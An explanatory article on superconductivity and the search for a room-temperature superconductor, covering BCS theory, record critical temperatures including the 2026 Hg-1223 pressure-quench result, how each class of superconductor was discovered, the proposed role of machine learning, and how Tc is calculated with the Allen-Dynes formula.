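# Can AI discover a room-temperature superconductor?

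## What is a superconductor, and how far are known ones from room temperature?

A superconductor is a material that carries electric current with no resistance once it is cold enough. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, at 4.2 kelvin (K), about four degrees above absolute zero. CERN's Large Hadron Collider and hospital MRI scanners now use superconducting magnets, as UC Davis' *Roadmap to Room Temperature Superconductivity* notes, but these magnets work only at very low temperatures. A material that superconducted at room temperature, about 295 K, and at ordinary atmospheric pressure would not need refrigeration. Nobody has found one, and several research groups now use artificial intelligence to search for it.

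A superconductor has two defining properties, zero electrical resistance and the Meissner effect (Zhang, Mao and Xie, 2024, *The preface*). In an ordinary metal, moving electrons bump into impurities and vibrating atoms and lose energy as heat, but in a superconducting ring a current keeps circulating with no battery to drive it. In the Meissner effect, a superconductor expels magnetic field from its interior as it cools below a certain temperature, called its critical temperature or Tc. Zero resistance alone does not explain this, because a metal that merely lost its resistance on cooling would trap whatever field was already inside it.

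Electrons repel one another, so superconductivity requires something to hold them together. In 1957, John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer proposed that the crystal itself provides the attraction, an explanation known as BCS theory. A passing electron pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly inward. The atoms are heavy and slow to spring back, so they briefly leave a patch of extra positive charge that attracts a second electron. The two electrons form a Cooper pair. Vast numbers of these pairs overlap and move together. An impurity then can't deflect a single electron without first breaking a pair, which takes a minimum energy called the gap. Above Tc, heat breaks up this collective state.

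In conventional superconductors, lattice vibrations (phonons) pair the electrons. Examples include mercury, niobium compounds and the hydrogen-rich compounds that superconduct under very high pressure. In unconventional superconductors, lattice vibrations do not explain the pairing. The best known of these are the cuprates, whose crystals contain flat layers of copper and oxygen. Others include certain iron compounds and the nickelates (nickel oxides). *Future Study of Dense Superconducting Hydrides at High Pressure* reports that BCS theory works well for conventional superconductors, but that a unified theory of high-temperature superconductivity "remains elusive".

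The basic BCS formula, in which the gap is about 1.76 times Tc in energy units, fits the cuprates badly. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) cites measured gaps of 45 to 70 thousandths of an electronvolt in the mercury-based cuprate Hg-1223. Even the lower figure gives a predicted Tc of about 295 K, but the material superconducts only up to 133 K.

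### Two kinds of computation

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard method for computing how electrons behave in a crystal. The exact quantum equations are impractical to solve for a real solid, because every electron's motion depends on that of all the others. DFT works instead with the electron density, which is how much electronic charge there is at each point in space, and uses an approximate term for the difficult part of the interaction. Given the positions of the atoms, a DFT program computes the crystal's total energy, the forces on its atoms and the energy levels its electrons can occupy. Researchers use these to work out whether the structure is stable, how it vibrates and how many electrons are available for pairing. DFT alone does not give Tc, but for conventional superconductors a second calculation can compute it from the DFT results. The approximate term also works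 poorly where electrons repel each other strongly, as in cuprates. In *Evidence for superconductivity at 190 K in a pressure-overdoped cuprate*, Mark, Do and colleagues (2026) ran DFT on their own material but relied on it only for a qualitative trend.

A machine-learning model learns from examples instead of starting from equations. Each example pairs a material's chemical formula or crystal structure with a known property, such as a measured Tc or an energy computed with DFT. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the known answers. The model can then estimate the property for other materials, usually in well under a second, while a DFT calculation may take hours or days. Models are appealing mainly because of this speed. Some models instead propose new crystal structures. greentech.at's *In Search of the Room Temperature Superconductor*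 describes a plan to combine precise calculations with machine learning to search the huge space of possible combinations more efficiently, and Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) credits machine learning with the discovery of two superconductors. However, a model's estimates tend to be less reliable for materials unlike its examples.

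### The records

The record superconducting temperature at ambient pressure has risen in jumps. Deng and colleagues trace it from mercury's 4.2 K to 23.2 K in thin films of a niobium-germanium compound in 1974, then to 93 K in an yttrium-based cuprate in 1987 and 133 K in Hg-1223 in 1993. The 1987 jump mattered in practice because it passed 77 K, the temperature at which liquid nitrogen boils, and liquid nitrogen is a far cheaper coolant than liquid helium.

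Every higher transition temperature reached after 1993 required high pressure. Experimenters squeeze a speck of material between the tips of two diamonds in a diamond anvil cell, reaching tens or hundreds of gigapascals (GPa). One gigapascal is about 10,000 atmospheres. The nickelate figures in the table below come from *Experimental Progress in Ambient-Pressure Superconducting Bilayer Nickelate Films* (Zhang and Yan, 2026) and a Chinese news report, *镍氧化物超导转变温度突破100 K* (Zhu, 2026). The hydride figures come from *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K...* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) and from Deng and colleagues. The figures for magnesium diboride and the iron compounds are standard textbook values.

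| Material | Kind | Year | Tc | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | conventional | 1911 | 4.2 K | ambient |
| Niobium-germanium (Nb₃Ge) film | conventional | 1974 | 23.2 K | ambient |
| Magnesium diboride (MgB₂) | conventional | 2001 | 39 K | ambient |
| Iron-based (samarium iron arsenide oxide) | unconventional | 2008 | about 55 K | ambient |
| Nickelate, thin film | unconventional | 2025 | above 40 K | ambient |
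| Nickelate, bulk | unconventional | 2026 | 100.5 K | high pressure |
| Cuprate Hg-1223 | unconventional | 1993 | 133 K | ambient |
| Cuprate Hg-1223 | unconventional | 1994 | 164 K | 31 GPa |
| Cuprate Hg-1223, after a pressure quench | unconventional | 2026 | 151 K | ambient |
| Cuprate Bi-2223 | unconventional | 2026 | 190 K | 60 GPa |
| Lanthanum hydride (LaH₁₀) | conventional | 2019 | 250–260 K | about 180–190 GPa |
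| Lanthanum-scandium hydride (LaSc₂H₂₄) | conventional | 2025 | 298 K | 260 GPa |

The superconductor in the last row already works at room temperature, in a sample at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across and at about 2.6 million atmospheres. The result is recent, and Science News' *When the pressure’s off, this superconductor appears to break records*, published some months later, still gives lanthanum hydride at 260 K as the highest confirmed temperature.

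These figures look more exact than they are, because resistance rarely vanishes at a single temperature. It starts to fall at the onset temperature and may not reach zero until many degrees lower. Most headline values are onsets. For the nickelate record, Zhu reports 93 K from the resistance onset, 97 K from the slope of the resistance curve and 100.5 K from a radio-frequency measurement, all for the same composition. In nickelate films, Zhang and Yan write, resistance often drops in two steps, and the second step pulls the temperature of true zero resistance well below the onset. A difference of five or ten kelvin between two reports can therefore come from the criterion rather than the material.

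### From 133 K to 151 K

The ambient-pressure record stood for more than three decades until March 2026, when University of Houston physicists led by Liangzi Deng and Ching-Wu Chu broke it with Hg-1223, the compound that already held it. Above 10 GPa, the Tc of Hg-1223 exceeds 150 K with no change in crystal structure, but this gain is normally lost when the pressure is released. The group wanted to know whether releasing the pressure fast enough, at a low enough temperature, would keep the crystal in its high-pressure state, much as diamond, which forms under pressure, persists at the Earth's surface. They call this method a pressure quench and had already used it successfully on antimony and iron selenide.

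Deng and colleagues cut five pieces, each about a tenth of a millimetre across, from three crystals and loaded them into diamond anvil cells with electrical contacts attached. They raised the pressure and measured the resistance on cooling, to find the Tc they hoped to keep after releasing the pressure. Then, with the cell at 77 K or 4.2 K, they released the screws that held the pressure and measured the resistance again as the sample warmed. The procedure can crack the diamonds and snap the contacts, which ends the measurement. "Everything flies apart," Chu told Science News. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, reports that the samples were also hard to recover for further tests.

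Five runs gave these onset temperatures:

| Pressure before release | Temperature at release | Tc under pressure | Tc after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.0 GPa | 77 K | 152 K | 139 K |
| 28.4 GPa | 4.2 K | 154 K | 147 K |
| 10.1 GPa | 4.2 K | 152 K | 147 K |
| 10.9 GPa | 4.2 K | 154 K | 149 K |
| 18.9 GPa | 4.2 K | 158 K | 151 K |

The temperature at release mattered far more than the pressure. A sample released at 77 K lost most of its gain, while one released at 4.2 K kept most of it, whether the pressure had been 10 GPa or 28 GPa. The lower pressure did give a sharper transition, with 7 K between the onset and the half-resistance point, compared with 19 K for the sample released from 28.4 GPa. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign of fewer defects.

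In a sixth run, the group released the pressure from 29.7 GPa. As the fifth piece then warmed, its resistance rose in what looked like a superconducting transition ending at 172 K. On the next cooling, the resistance showed no clear drop at that temperature. The group tried repeatedly to reproduce the transition but failed, and they leave its nature open.

The paper describes the 151 K result as reproducible, but only one of the runs above reached it. The three other cold releases gave 147 to 149 K, so "around 150 K" is a safer reading. The reported gain of 18 K also mixes two criteria, because the starting value of 133 K comes from a magnetic measurement on an untouched crystal, while 151 K is a resistance onset. By the resistance criterion, one of the samples already showed 137 K under a slight pressure of 0.5 GPa, before any quench. Using resistance for both values, the gain is probably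 nearer 14 or 15 K, though the result is still a record.

Science News notes that the group did not explicitly show the resistance reaching zero, a stricter test that is difficult to carry out inside a diamond anvil cell. They did show that a larger current shifted the whole transition to lower temperatures, as it should in a superconductor. They also moved one quenched sample from its cell to a magnetometer and found that about 78% of its volume was superconducting, so the effect was not confined to a few thin threads in the crystal. But the sample's Tc had by then dropped to about 140 K, perhaps because it had warmed to room temperature during the move, so this measurement does not show bulk superconductivity at 151 K. James Hamlin, a University of Florida physicist who was not involved in the work, was not very concerned that zero resistance was not shown, because Hg-1223 is undoubtedly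 a superconductor. He considers this claim far more straightforward than the discredited ones of recent years.

The gain in Tc from quenching generally decays above about 200 K. One sample with a Tc of 149 K kept nearly all of it for three days in the cell at 77 K, despite repeated warming to 160 or 170 K. Another sample's Tc fell from 147 to 143 K after it was warmed to room temperature once. The record material therefore has to stay cold even in storage, and it exists only as specks, so nobody can make a cable from it.

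It is not settled why any of the gain survives. X-ray measurements found the same crystal structure before and after the quench, but one diffraction peak had broadened from 0.12 to 0.20 degrees, which points to strain and defects. Deng and colleagues suspect that these preserve the high-pressure state, and the decay on warming fits this explanation, since heat can remove strain and defects. The group's DFT calculations also suggest that at about 12.5 GPa, electrons from the oxygen atoms above and below the copper layers begin to contribute to conduction, and the number of states available for pairing jumps. An energy barrier between the two electronic arrangements might then trap the crystal in the high-pressure one. However, two of the successful releases started from 10.1 and 10.9 GPa, below the pressure calculated for this change. DFT describes cuprates only roughly, so the mismatch doesn't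 rule out the idea.

Machine learning played no part in the method. Deng told Dumé that the team now wants to use theoretical modelling and AI to identify other materials that suit a pressure quench. Theoretical chemist Eva Zurek, of the University at Buffalo, warned in Science News that the method will not work for every material, because the material must keep its properties for a while after the pressure is removed.

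### The remaining gap

The ambient-pressure record of 151 K is 144 K below room temperature (295 K), a gap about eight times as large as the record's rise since 1993. No known physical law rules out closing it. In *The path to room-temperature superconductivity*, Prasankumar, Julian and colleagues (2026) argue that superconductivity appears in so many materials and conditions that it is almost a generic property of nonmagnetic metals, and they conclude that high-temperature superconductivity is possible but hard to achieve. The past rate of progress is a poor basis for either optimism or pessimism, because the record rose 70 K between 1974 and 1987 but did not rise between 1993 and 2026.

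Two later reports, both from August 2026, give higher Tc values for materials outside the hydride family. Mark and colleagues squeezed Bi-2223, a bismuth-based cuprate with a Tc of 109 K at ambient pressure, and found magnetic signs of superconductivity at 190 K under 60 GPa. That would be the highest Tc for any cuprate, but it depends on how evenly the pressure acts. Samples in a stiffer surrounding powder showed no rise in Tc above 30 GPa. The most direct magnetic method was used only up to 39 GPa, so the values above that pressure rest on less direct methods. It is not known whether a quench could preserve any of the gain once the pressure is released.

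The other report, if correct, would close the gap completely. In *High-Temperature Superconductivity of the Fe-Se-H compound*, Bondarenko, Prokhorov and colleagues (2026) diffused hydrogen into iron selenide, which on its own superconducts at 8 K, and claim that the resulting powder superconducts at 295 K and normal pressure. Their evidence is that the powder's microwave absorption changes with the magnetic field. Magnetic impurities, an obvious worry in an iron compound, can also cause this, and the abstract mentions neither zero resistance nor a direct measurement of field expulsion. Unless both are measured and confirm the claim, the ambient-pressure record as of December 2026 remains 151 K.

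## What separates a higher critical temperature from a new class of superconductor?

The pressure quench raised the Tc of Hg-1223 to 151 K, but Hg-1223 was already a known superconductor. The first cuprate, discovered in 1986, had a Tc of only 35 K, but it introduced a class that has included every ambient-pressure record holder since. *Unconventional Superconductivity* (2017) counts more than 200 cuprates. Few physicists would consider the quench the bigger discovery, even though it reached a much higher Tc.

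What the first cuprate had, and the quench did not, was a new class. Hirsch, Maple and Marsiglio (2015), in *Superconducting materials classes*, use the word for a set of materials with closely related structure, composition and properties, whose members presumably pair their electrons in the same way. They sort the known superconductors into 32 classes. A discovery can raise Tc within a class or open a new one, and a new class may or may not bring a new pairing mechanism. That gives four grades of discovery:

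| Grade | Example | Effect on Tc |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a known compound by doping, strain or pressure | Squeezing Hg-1223 to 31 GPa | from 133 K to 164 K |
| New member of a known class | Yttrium-based cuprate, 1987 | from 35 K to 93 K |
| New class, known pairing mechanism | Magnesium diboride (MgB₂), 2001 | conventional record at ambient pressure from 23 K to 39 K |
| New class, new pairing mechanism | First cuprate, 1986 | overall record from 23 K to 35 K |

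It can take years to tell which grade a discovery belongs to. MgB₂ had such a high Tc for a simple compound that physicists first proposed several unconventional explanations, but most later settled on lattice vibrations. The high-pressure hydrides are a borderline case. Hirsch and colleagues put all hydrogen-rich superconductors in one class dating from 1970, when the highest Tc among them was about 10 K. By their classification, lanthanum hydride is a new member of an old class. But its hydrogen atoms form cages around the metal, a building block that the early hydrides lacked, so it makes more sense to treat it as part of a new class with a known mechanism.

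A new class also does not guarantee a high Tc. Hirsch and colleagues list eleven unconventional classes, five of which have never exceeded 5 K at ambient pressure. The cuprates doped with positive charge carriers are the only confirmed class of any kind in their table with a Tc above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen.

### How physicists found the known classes

*Unconventional superconductivity in the Kondo-lattice system CeCu2Si2* (Steglich, 2023) describes the discovery of the first heavy-fermion superconductor as an accident. Heavy-fermion metals are compounds whose conduction electrons behave as if they were up to a thousand times heavier than normal. In 1977 and 1978, Frank Steglich and colleagues in Cologne were studying how one of them, a compound of cerium, copper and silicon, conducts electricity. Its resistance was still changing at 1.5 K, the lowest temperature they could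 reach, so Steglich moved the sample to a colder, home-made cryostat to see where the resistance would level off. Instead, the resistance vanished near 0.5 K.

The first write-up attributed the superconductivity to an impurity, because X-rays had shown that the sample was not pure. Steglich doubted this, got cleaner samples from a chemist in Darmstadt, and by February 1979 had shown that the compound itself superconducts. Many physicists did not believe it. Experiments in 1958 had shown that magnetic atoms weaken superconductivity in lanthanum even at a concentration of 1%, and here every cerium atom was magnetic. Two samples prepared in the same way could also give quite different results. Other papers cited the discovery only three times in 1980, according to *40 Years of SCES at Los Alamos* (2023). Opinion changed after 1983, when a second compound, made of uranium and beryllium, was found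 to behave similarly.

Organic superconductors came out of the search for a room-temperature superconductor. In 1964 William Little proposed that electrons in a suitable organic molecule could pair without phonons and superconduct at room temperature. Nobody ever made the molecule, as *Interacting Electrons in One Dimension* (2016) recounts, but the attempt led chemists to make organic crystals that conduct like metals. In 1979 Klaus Bechgaard synthesized one that superconducts at 1.1 K under 0.65 GPa of pressure. According to *Organic Superconductors* (2012), its electrons probably pair without phonons, though not in the way Little proposed.

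The discoverers of the cuprates were also looking for a high Tc. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) explain that they started from the Jahn-Teller effect, in which certain metal ions, including some of nickel and copper, distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them. An electron moving through such a crystal should drag the distortion along with it, which they took to mean strong electron-phonon coupling and therefore a high Tc.

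Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller began at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1983 with oxides of lanthanum and nickel. For two years they swapped one element after another and saw no superconductivity. Then, in late 1985, Bednorz read an article by three French scientists about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. The French group was interested in the material as a catalyst and had measured its conductivity only down to −100 °C. Bednorz made samples and measured them in mid-January 1986. Their resistance suddenly halved at 11 K. Within two weeks, he and Müller had raised the onset of the drop to 35 K by varying the composition and heat treatment.

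Luck also played a part in the synthesis. They tried to reproduce the French compound, which does not superconduct, but their method of preparation gave a mixture of two phases, including the layered compound that does. Their original reasoning has not held up well, since most physicists now suspect that magnetism, not lattice distortion, binds the electron pairs in cuprates. In *Epilogue* (2015), a collection of short essays by Chu, Canfield and other experimenters, Richard Greene uses the cuprates as an example of how a working hypothesis can help even if it is wrong.

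Magnesium diboride had been known for about half a century when Jun Akimitsu's group found in 2001 that it superconducts at 39 K. It contains two common elements and its pairing is conventional, so this was the discovery theorists had the best chance of making first. Norman (2016) points out in *Materials Design for New Superconductors* that they did not, and later predictions of related superconductors, such as a lithium borocarbide, failed. Missing it was partly excusable, since Pickett (2023), in *Room Temperature Superconductivity*, dates the first full calculations of electron-phonon coupling in real materials to around 2000.

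Hideo Hosono's group in Tokyo, known for its work on transparent semiconductors, came across the iron-based class in 2006 when it found that a layered iron phosphide containing lanthanum superconducts at about 5 K, a result that would have interested few people on its own. In 2008 the group raised Tc to 26 K by replacing the phosphorus with arsenic. Other laboratories passed 50 K within months by replacing the lanthanum with other rare-earth elements.

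Among unconventional superconductors, the nickelates come closest to a class found by design. Nickel is next to copper in the periodic table, and researchers tried to make nickel oxides that imitate the cuprates. Norman surveyed the attempts in 2016 and found insulators with some cuprate-like behaviour, but no superconductors. In 2019 Danfeng Li, Harold Hwang and colleagues at Stanford succeeded with a thin film of neodymium strontium nickelate, which superconducts at 9 to 15 K. They had to remove oxygen from the film to get nickel into the right electronic state. The analogy with copper was sound, but researchers took more than thirty years to find a nickel compound for which it worked.

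Pickett writes that new classes have been found "almost entirely by serendipity". This is fair for the heavy fermions and the first iron compound, but the people who found the organics, cuprates and nickelates were looking for superconductors and had reasons, good or bad, to look where they did. Hosono is probably more accurate when he says that most breakthrough materials appear by chance, but during concentrated effort. His later project tested more than 1,000 materials for superconductivity and other useful properties, and about 3% were successes.

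No theory predicted the compound and its Tc in any of the six stories. As of 2025, no theory of unconventional superconductivity had predicted a new high-Tc family, according to *Real-space orbital tiling approach for the design of novel superconductors* (2025). The high-pressure hydrides are the main exception, because theorists calculated the compounds before experimenters made them, but pairing in the hydrides is conventional.

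### Jumps and plateaus

Progress within a class tends to be fast at first and then stop. The table compares the first member of each class with the best one so far at ambient pressure.

| Class | First member | Its Tc | Best in class at ambient pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-fermion | cerium copper silicide, 1979 | 0.5 K | about 2 K |
| Organic | Bechgaard's salt, 1979 | 1.1 K (at 0.65 GPa) | 13.4 K |
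| Cuprate | barium lanthanum copper oxide, 1986 | 35 K | 133 K (151 K after a quench) |
| Magnesium diboride | MgB₂, 2001 | 39 K | 39 K |
| Iron-based | iron phosphide, 2006 | 5 K | about 55 K |
| Nickelate | neodymium strontium nickelate film, 2019 | 9–15 K | above 40 K |

By Pickett's estimate, the record critical temperature rose by about 3 K per decade and then stalled until the cuprates were discovered. The first cuprate raised it by only 12 K, but later cuprates added another 98 K in seven years. Maw-Kuen Wu, Ching-Wu Chu and colleagues achieved the largest increase in 1987 by replacing lanthanum with the smaller yttrium. Bismuth and thallium compounds reached 107 K and 125 K in 1988, and the mercury compounds followed. Chemists have made many more cuprates since, but none has a higher critical temperature at ambient pressure than the mercury compounds.

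Incremental work can therefore raise Tc substantially. Most of the rise came from adding members to a known class, but only because the class was new and unexplored. Once the good compounds were found, more of the same work brought little. The first Tc measured in a class is also a poor guide to how high the class will eventually reach. In 2006 the iron compounds, at 5 K, looked no more promising than many others, while the Tc of MgB₂ is still the 39 K first measured.

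Rules based on known superconductors did not help anyone find a new class. Bernd Matthias, who discovered hundreds of superconductors between the 1950s and 1970s, favoured cubic crystals with many electrons available for pairing. His unwritten advice was to avoid oxygen, magnetism, insulators and theorists. These rules worked well for niobium alloys and related materials, but the cuprates break nearly all of them, because they are layered oxides and, without doping, magnetic insulators. Theory was no better a guide at the time. In the essays collected by Chu and colleagues, Robert Dynes recalls that physicists of his generation, confident in BCS theory, expected nothing above 30 K.

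Greene has since proposed new rules, which favour layers, nearby magnetism, interfaces and light elements. These rules are reasonable but mostly describe the cuprates, the iron compounds and the hydrides, so they might fail on the next class as Matthias's rules did on the cuprates.

### A plan to make discovery less accidental

*The path to room-temperature superconductivity* (Prasankumar et al., PNAS, March 2026) proposes replacing this trial and error with a coordinated programme. It divides the problem into two "grand challenges": roughly, finding new compounds and improving known ones.

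Theorists can now predict conventional superconductors much faster than anyone can make them. Most predictions show that a crystal is dynamically stable, meaning that its atoms spring back if nudged. Far fewer show that it is thermodynamically stable, meaning that no other arrangement or mixture of the same elements has lower energy. A dynamically stable crystal can still never form, because its elements form a lower-energy arrangement or mixture instead. Prasankumar and colleagues think a lack of thermodynamic stability is more often what prevents a predicted material from being made. Heil, one of those colleagues, describes the change of emphasis in *Paper published in PNAS* as moving beyond predicting critical temperatures alone.

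The Engineering Challenge concerns six "knobs" for changing a superconductor:

| Knob | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doping | change the number of charge carriers | turns insulating cuprates into superconductors |
| Pressure and strain | change the spacing of the atoms | a lanthanum nickelate reaches about 80 K at 14 GPa, and 20–45 K in strained films at ambient pressure |
| Interfaces | grow one material on another | two oxide insulators superconduct where they meet |
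| Low dimensions | confine electrons to sheets, wires or grains | two graphene sheets superconduct when slightly twisted |
| Light | fire infrared pulses at the material | a brief superconducting-like state in a cuprate, still debated |
| Nascent approaches | use optical cavities, artificial structures or quasicrystals | no experiment has yet shown that a cavity raises Tc |

Researchers can rarely tell in advance how an adjustment such as pressure or thinning will change a material's Tc. Pressure raises Tc in Hg-1223 but lowers it in optimally doped yttrium cuprate. Luo (2025), in *Hunting for Room Temperature Superconductors*, gives a Tc of 9 K for bulk iron selenide and 65 K or more for a single layer on strontium titanate. Physicists still disagree about how much of that gain comes from vibrations in the substrate and how much from charge crossing the interface. Most of these adjustments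 tune a known compound, but twisted graphene superconducts even though neither sheet does alone.

Machine learning's main role is in the Prediction Challenge. Prasankumar and colleagues want to use computation for fast screening and for the harder work of predicting which competing phases will form, how defects and disorder change a compound's stability, and what recipe would produce it. They also want laboratories to report failed syntheses to the modellers to improve the next round of predictions. They expect the gains to come from better algorithms rather than new physics, much as in protein folding.

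There is a gap between that plan and the record-holding materials. Current high-throughput searches mostly cover compounds of up to three elements with small repeating units, because larger ones take too much computation, which leaves little training data. Hg-1223, one of the record holders, contains five elements. Prasankumar and colleagues also point out that several groups have used machine learning to look for more cuprates, and that this is a different task from predicting a new unconventional class. They offer no method for predicting a new class, only the hope that better understanding will lead to one.

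The paper is a proposal, and its authors have a stake in it. A fund managed by the company Intellectual Ventures sponsored the work, several authors are its employees or consultants, and the disclosures list patent filings on high-temperature superconductors. These interests are a reason to treat the claim that room-temperature superconductivity is "closer than ever before" as advocacy, but they don't make the diagnosis wrong.

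### Why a high Tc is not enough

The most widely used superconductor, the niobium-titanium alloy in MRI magnets, has a Tc below 10 K. Hg-1223 has a Tc more than ten times as high but no comparable use. Luo notes that it is toxic, sensitive to air and hard to make. A practical superconductor also has to carry a large current, stay superconducting in a strong magnetic field, bend without breaking and cost little, and a high Tc does not guarantee any of these.

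Turning a high-Tc material into usable wire can take a lot of work. Liquid nitrogen is cold enough to make the yttrium cuprate YBa₂Cu₃O₇ (YBCO) superconduct, so many people in 1987 expected cheap power lines and magnets to follow soon. Manufacturers took roughly two decades to make good YBCO wire in kilometre lengths.

A superconductor is weakest near its Tc. The critical current density is the most current a material can carry per unit of cross-section without resistance, and the critical field is the magnetic field that destroys its superconductivity. Both are zero at Tc and grow as the material cools. In YBCO, a magnetic field also enters the material as thin tubes called vortices. A current pushes the vortices sideways, and their motion wastes energy, so resistance returns well below the critical field. Manufacturers add tiny defects to pin the vortices in place, but at 77 K heat shakes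 many of them loose. Engineers building strong YBCO magnets for fusion reactors therefore cool them to about 20 K, even though the material superconducts at 93 K. Similarly, a material with a Tc of exactly 295 K could carry no current without resistance in a 295 K room. It would need a Tc well above that to carry a useful current without cooling.

Grain boundaries are a worse problem. An ordinary piece of YBCO consists of many small crystals, or grains, that point in different directions. Cooper pairs in cuprates are only about 2 nanometres in size, compared with 38 in niobium, so even a thin disturbed layer between two grains can interrupt the supercurrent. As a rough rule, the current that can cross a boundary falls tenfold for every 10 degrees of misalignment. Manufacturers make some other superconducting wires by packing powder into a metal tube, but a YBCO wire made this way carries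 very little current because its grains are misaligned.

Manufacturers solved this by making YBCO wire almost as a single crystal. They coat a flexible metal tape with several thin oxide layers whose grains line up to within a few degrees, then grow a film of YBCO about a micrometre or two thick on top. The superconductor makes up a small percentage of the finished tape. Most of the cost comes from this slow, precise process rather than the raw materials, and Luo attributes the tapes' continued high price to complex production. MgB₂ has less than half the Tc of YBCO, but its electron pairs are larger and its grain boundaries do little to reduce the current it can carry, so the powder method works for it.

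Nobody could have predicted these properties from the Tc, and sometimes they turn out better than expected. Niobium-tin was found to be a superconductor in 1954, but it took until around 1961 for researchers at Bell Labs to make it into wire and find that it carried enormous currents in strong magnetic fields. Ted Geballe, who was involved, recalls in the same collection of essays that this was "totally unexpected". According to the accepted theory, brittle superconductors of that kind were useless for carrying current.

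The last requirement is that the material survives under ordinary conditions. YBCO does, although it turns into an insulator if it loses too much oxygen during heating. The hydrides do not. Song and colleagues repeated their room-temperature result over thirteen experimental runs, but always at 195 GPa or more. The sample has to stay squeezed between the tips of two diamonds to hold that pressure, so it can't be used as a wire.

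## How is a critical temperature calculated, and does physics set a ceiling?

Physicists can calculate the Tc of a conventional superconductor before anyone has made it, as they did for the high-pressure hydrides. Most machine-learning searches for conventional superconductors either run this calculation or train on its results, so its errors affect their predictions. The theory behind the calculation also bears on whether lattice vibrations can pair electrons at all at 295 K and ambient pressure.

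### From crystal structure to Tc

The calculation starts with DFT. The program shifts the atoms in the crystal's repeating unit until the forces on them vanish, then computes the electronic bands, which are the energies an electron can have at each momentum. Electrons fill the lowest-energy states first, and the highest filled energy is the Fermi energy. Only electrons very close to this energy can rearrange into pairs, so it helps to have many states there, as measured by the density of states, N(0).

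To find the phonons, the program next nudges the atoms, computes the forces that pull them back and derives the frequency of every vibration. If the crystal is dynamically unstable, at least one frequency is imaginary. Physicists often give these frequencies in kelvin, as the energy of one quantum of vibration divided by Boltzmann's constant. The frequencies are roughly 100 K or less for heavy lead atoms and can exceed 3,000 K for hydrogen atoms in a hydride.

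An atom that moves also changes the electric potential around it, and this can scatter an electron from one state at the Fermi energy, k, into another, k′. The matrix element M(k,k′) measures how strongly. The program averages its square over all pairs of states at the Fermi energy and sorts the result by phonon frequency, which gives the spectral function:

α²F(ω) = N(0) × ⟨ |M(k,k′)|² δ(ω − ω_ph) ⟩

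Here ω_ph is the frequency of the phonon that takes the electron from k to k′, and the δ function picks out phonons of frequency ω. The brackets stand for the average, and N(0) counts states of one spin direction. Both k and k′ range over three dimensions, so the average needs a very fine grid. Pickett says this step is still time-consuming despite decades of better algorithms, and some groups now train neural networks to predict α²F(ω) instead.

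Two numbers summarize this function:

λ = 2 ∫ [α²F(ω)/ω] dω

ω_log = exp{ (2/λ) ∫ ln ω [α²F(ω)/ω] dω }

The first, λ, is the total electron-phonon coupling. The second, ω_log, is a geometric average of the phonon frequencies, weighted by each vibration's share of λ. Low-frequency vibrations lower it much more than they would lower an ordinary average. If half of λ came from vibrations at 100 K and half from vibrations at 1,600 K, the ordinary average would be 850 K, but ω_log would be 400 K.

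The last ingredient is the repulsion between electrons. Because the lattice responds slowly, the first electron has moved away by the time the second one arrives, which weakens the repulsion. The Coulomb term μ* measures the remaining repulsion and is usually 0.10 to 0.15. Most calculations assume a value for μ* instead of computing it.

In 1975 Philip Allen and Robert Dynes refined an earlier formula by William McMillan that combines the three numbers:

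Tc = (ω_log / 1.2) × exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ)) ]

They fitted it to more than 200 numerical solutions of the Eliashberg equations, the extension of BCS theory to strong coupling.

With μ* = 0.1, ω_log = 300 K and λ = 1, the top of the fraction is 2.08 and the bottom is 1 − 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.838, so the exponential is 0.084. Multiplying it by 300/1.2 = 250 K gives a Tc of about 21 K. With the same μ*, ω_log = 1,500 K and λ = 2, the exponential is 0.173 and Tc is about 216 K. Allen and Dynes also multiplied the formula by two correction factors, one for strong coupling and one for the shape of the spectrum. According to Pickett, each can add 10 to 15% in the compressed hydrides. In the second example, the strong-coupling factor is 1.13, which raises Tc to about 244 K.

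Semenok, Altshuler and Yuzbashyan (2024), in *Fundamental limits on the electron-phonon coupling and superconducting Tc*, list λ and ω_log for a range of superconductors. With μ* = 0.1 and no correction factors, the formula gives these results for four of them:

| Material | λ | ω_log | Tc from formula | Measured Tc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niobium | 0.82–1.05 | 163 K | 8–12 K | 9.2 K |
| Niobium-tin | 1.6–1.8 | 142 K | 17–19 K | 17.9 K |
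| Lead-bismuth alloy, amorphous | 3.0 | 33 K | 6 K | 7.0 K |
| LaH₁₀ at 214 GPa | 2.06 | 1,340 K | 197 K | 245 K |

The lead-bismuth alloy has stronger coupling than lanthanum hydride, but its ω_log is forty times lower, and so it superconducts only at 7 K.

### How errors in λ become errors in Tc

When λ is only a little larger than μ*, the denominator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Because the fraction is inside an exponential, a small error in either number can greatly change the calculated critical temperature. The table shows the effect of overestimating λ by 10%, again with μ* = 0.1.

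| ω_log | True λ | True Tc | Tc with λ 10% too high | Error in Tc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 0.4 | 1.3 K | 2.1 K | +65% |
| 300 K | 1.0 | 21 K | 24 K | +15% |
| 1,500 K | 2.0 | 216 K | 230 K | +6% |

Similarly, raising μ* from 0.10 to 0.13 cuts the first Tc by more than half, to about 0.5 K, but lowers the last only from 216 K to 201 K.

The full calculation is reasonably accurate for known materials. *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure* (Flores-Livas, Boeri and colleagues, 2019) reports that calculated critical temperatures for the superconducting elements usually fall within 20% of experiment. A newer method, density functional theory for superconductors, computes the Coulomb repulsion instead of assuming μ*. Pickett cites a test on five elements in which its largest error was 0.7 K.

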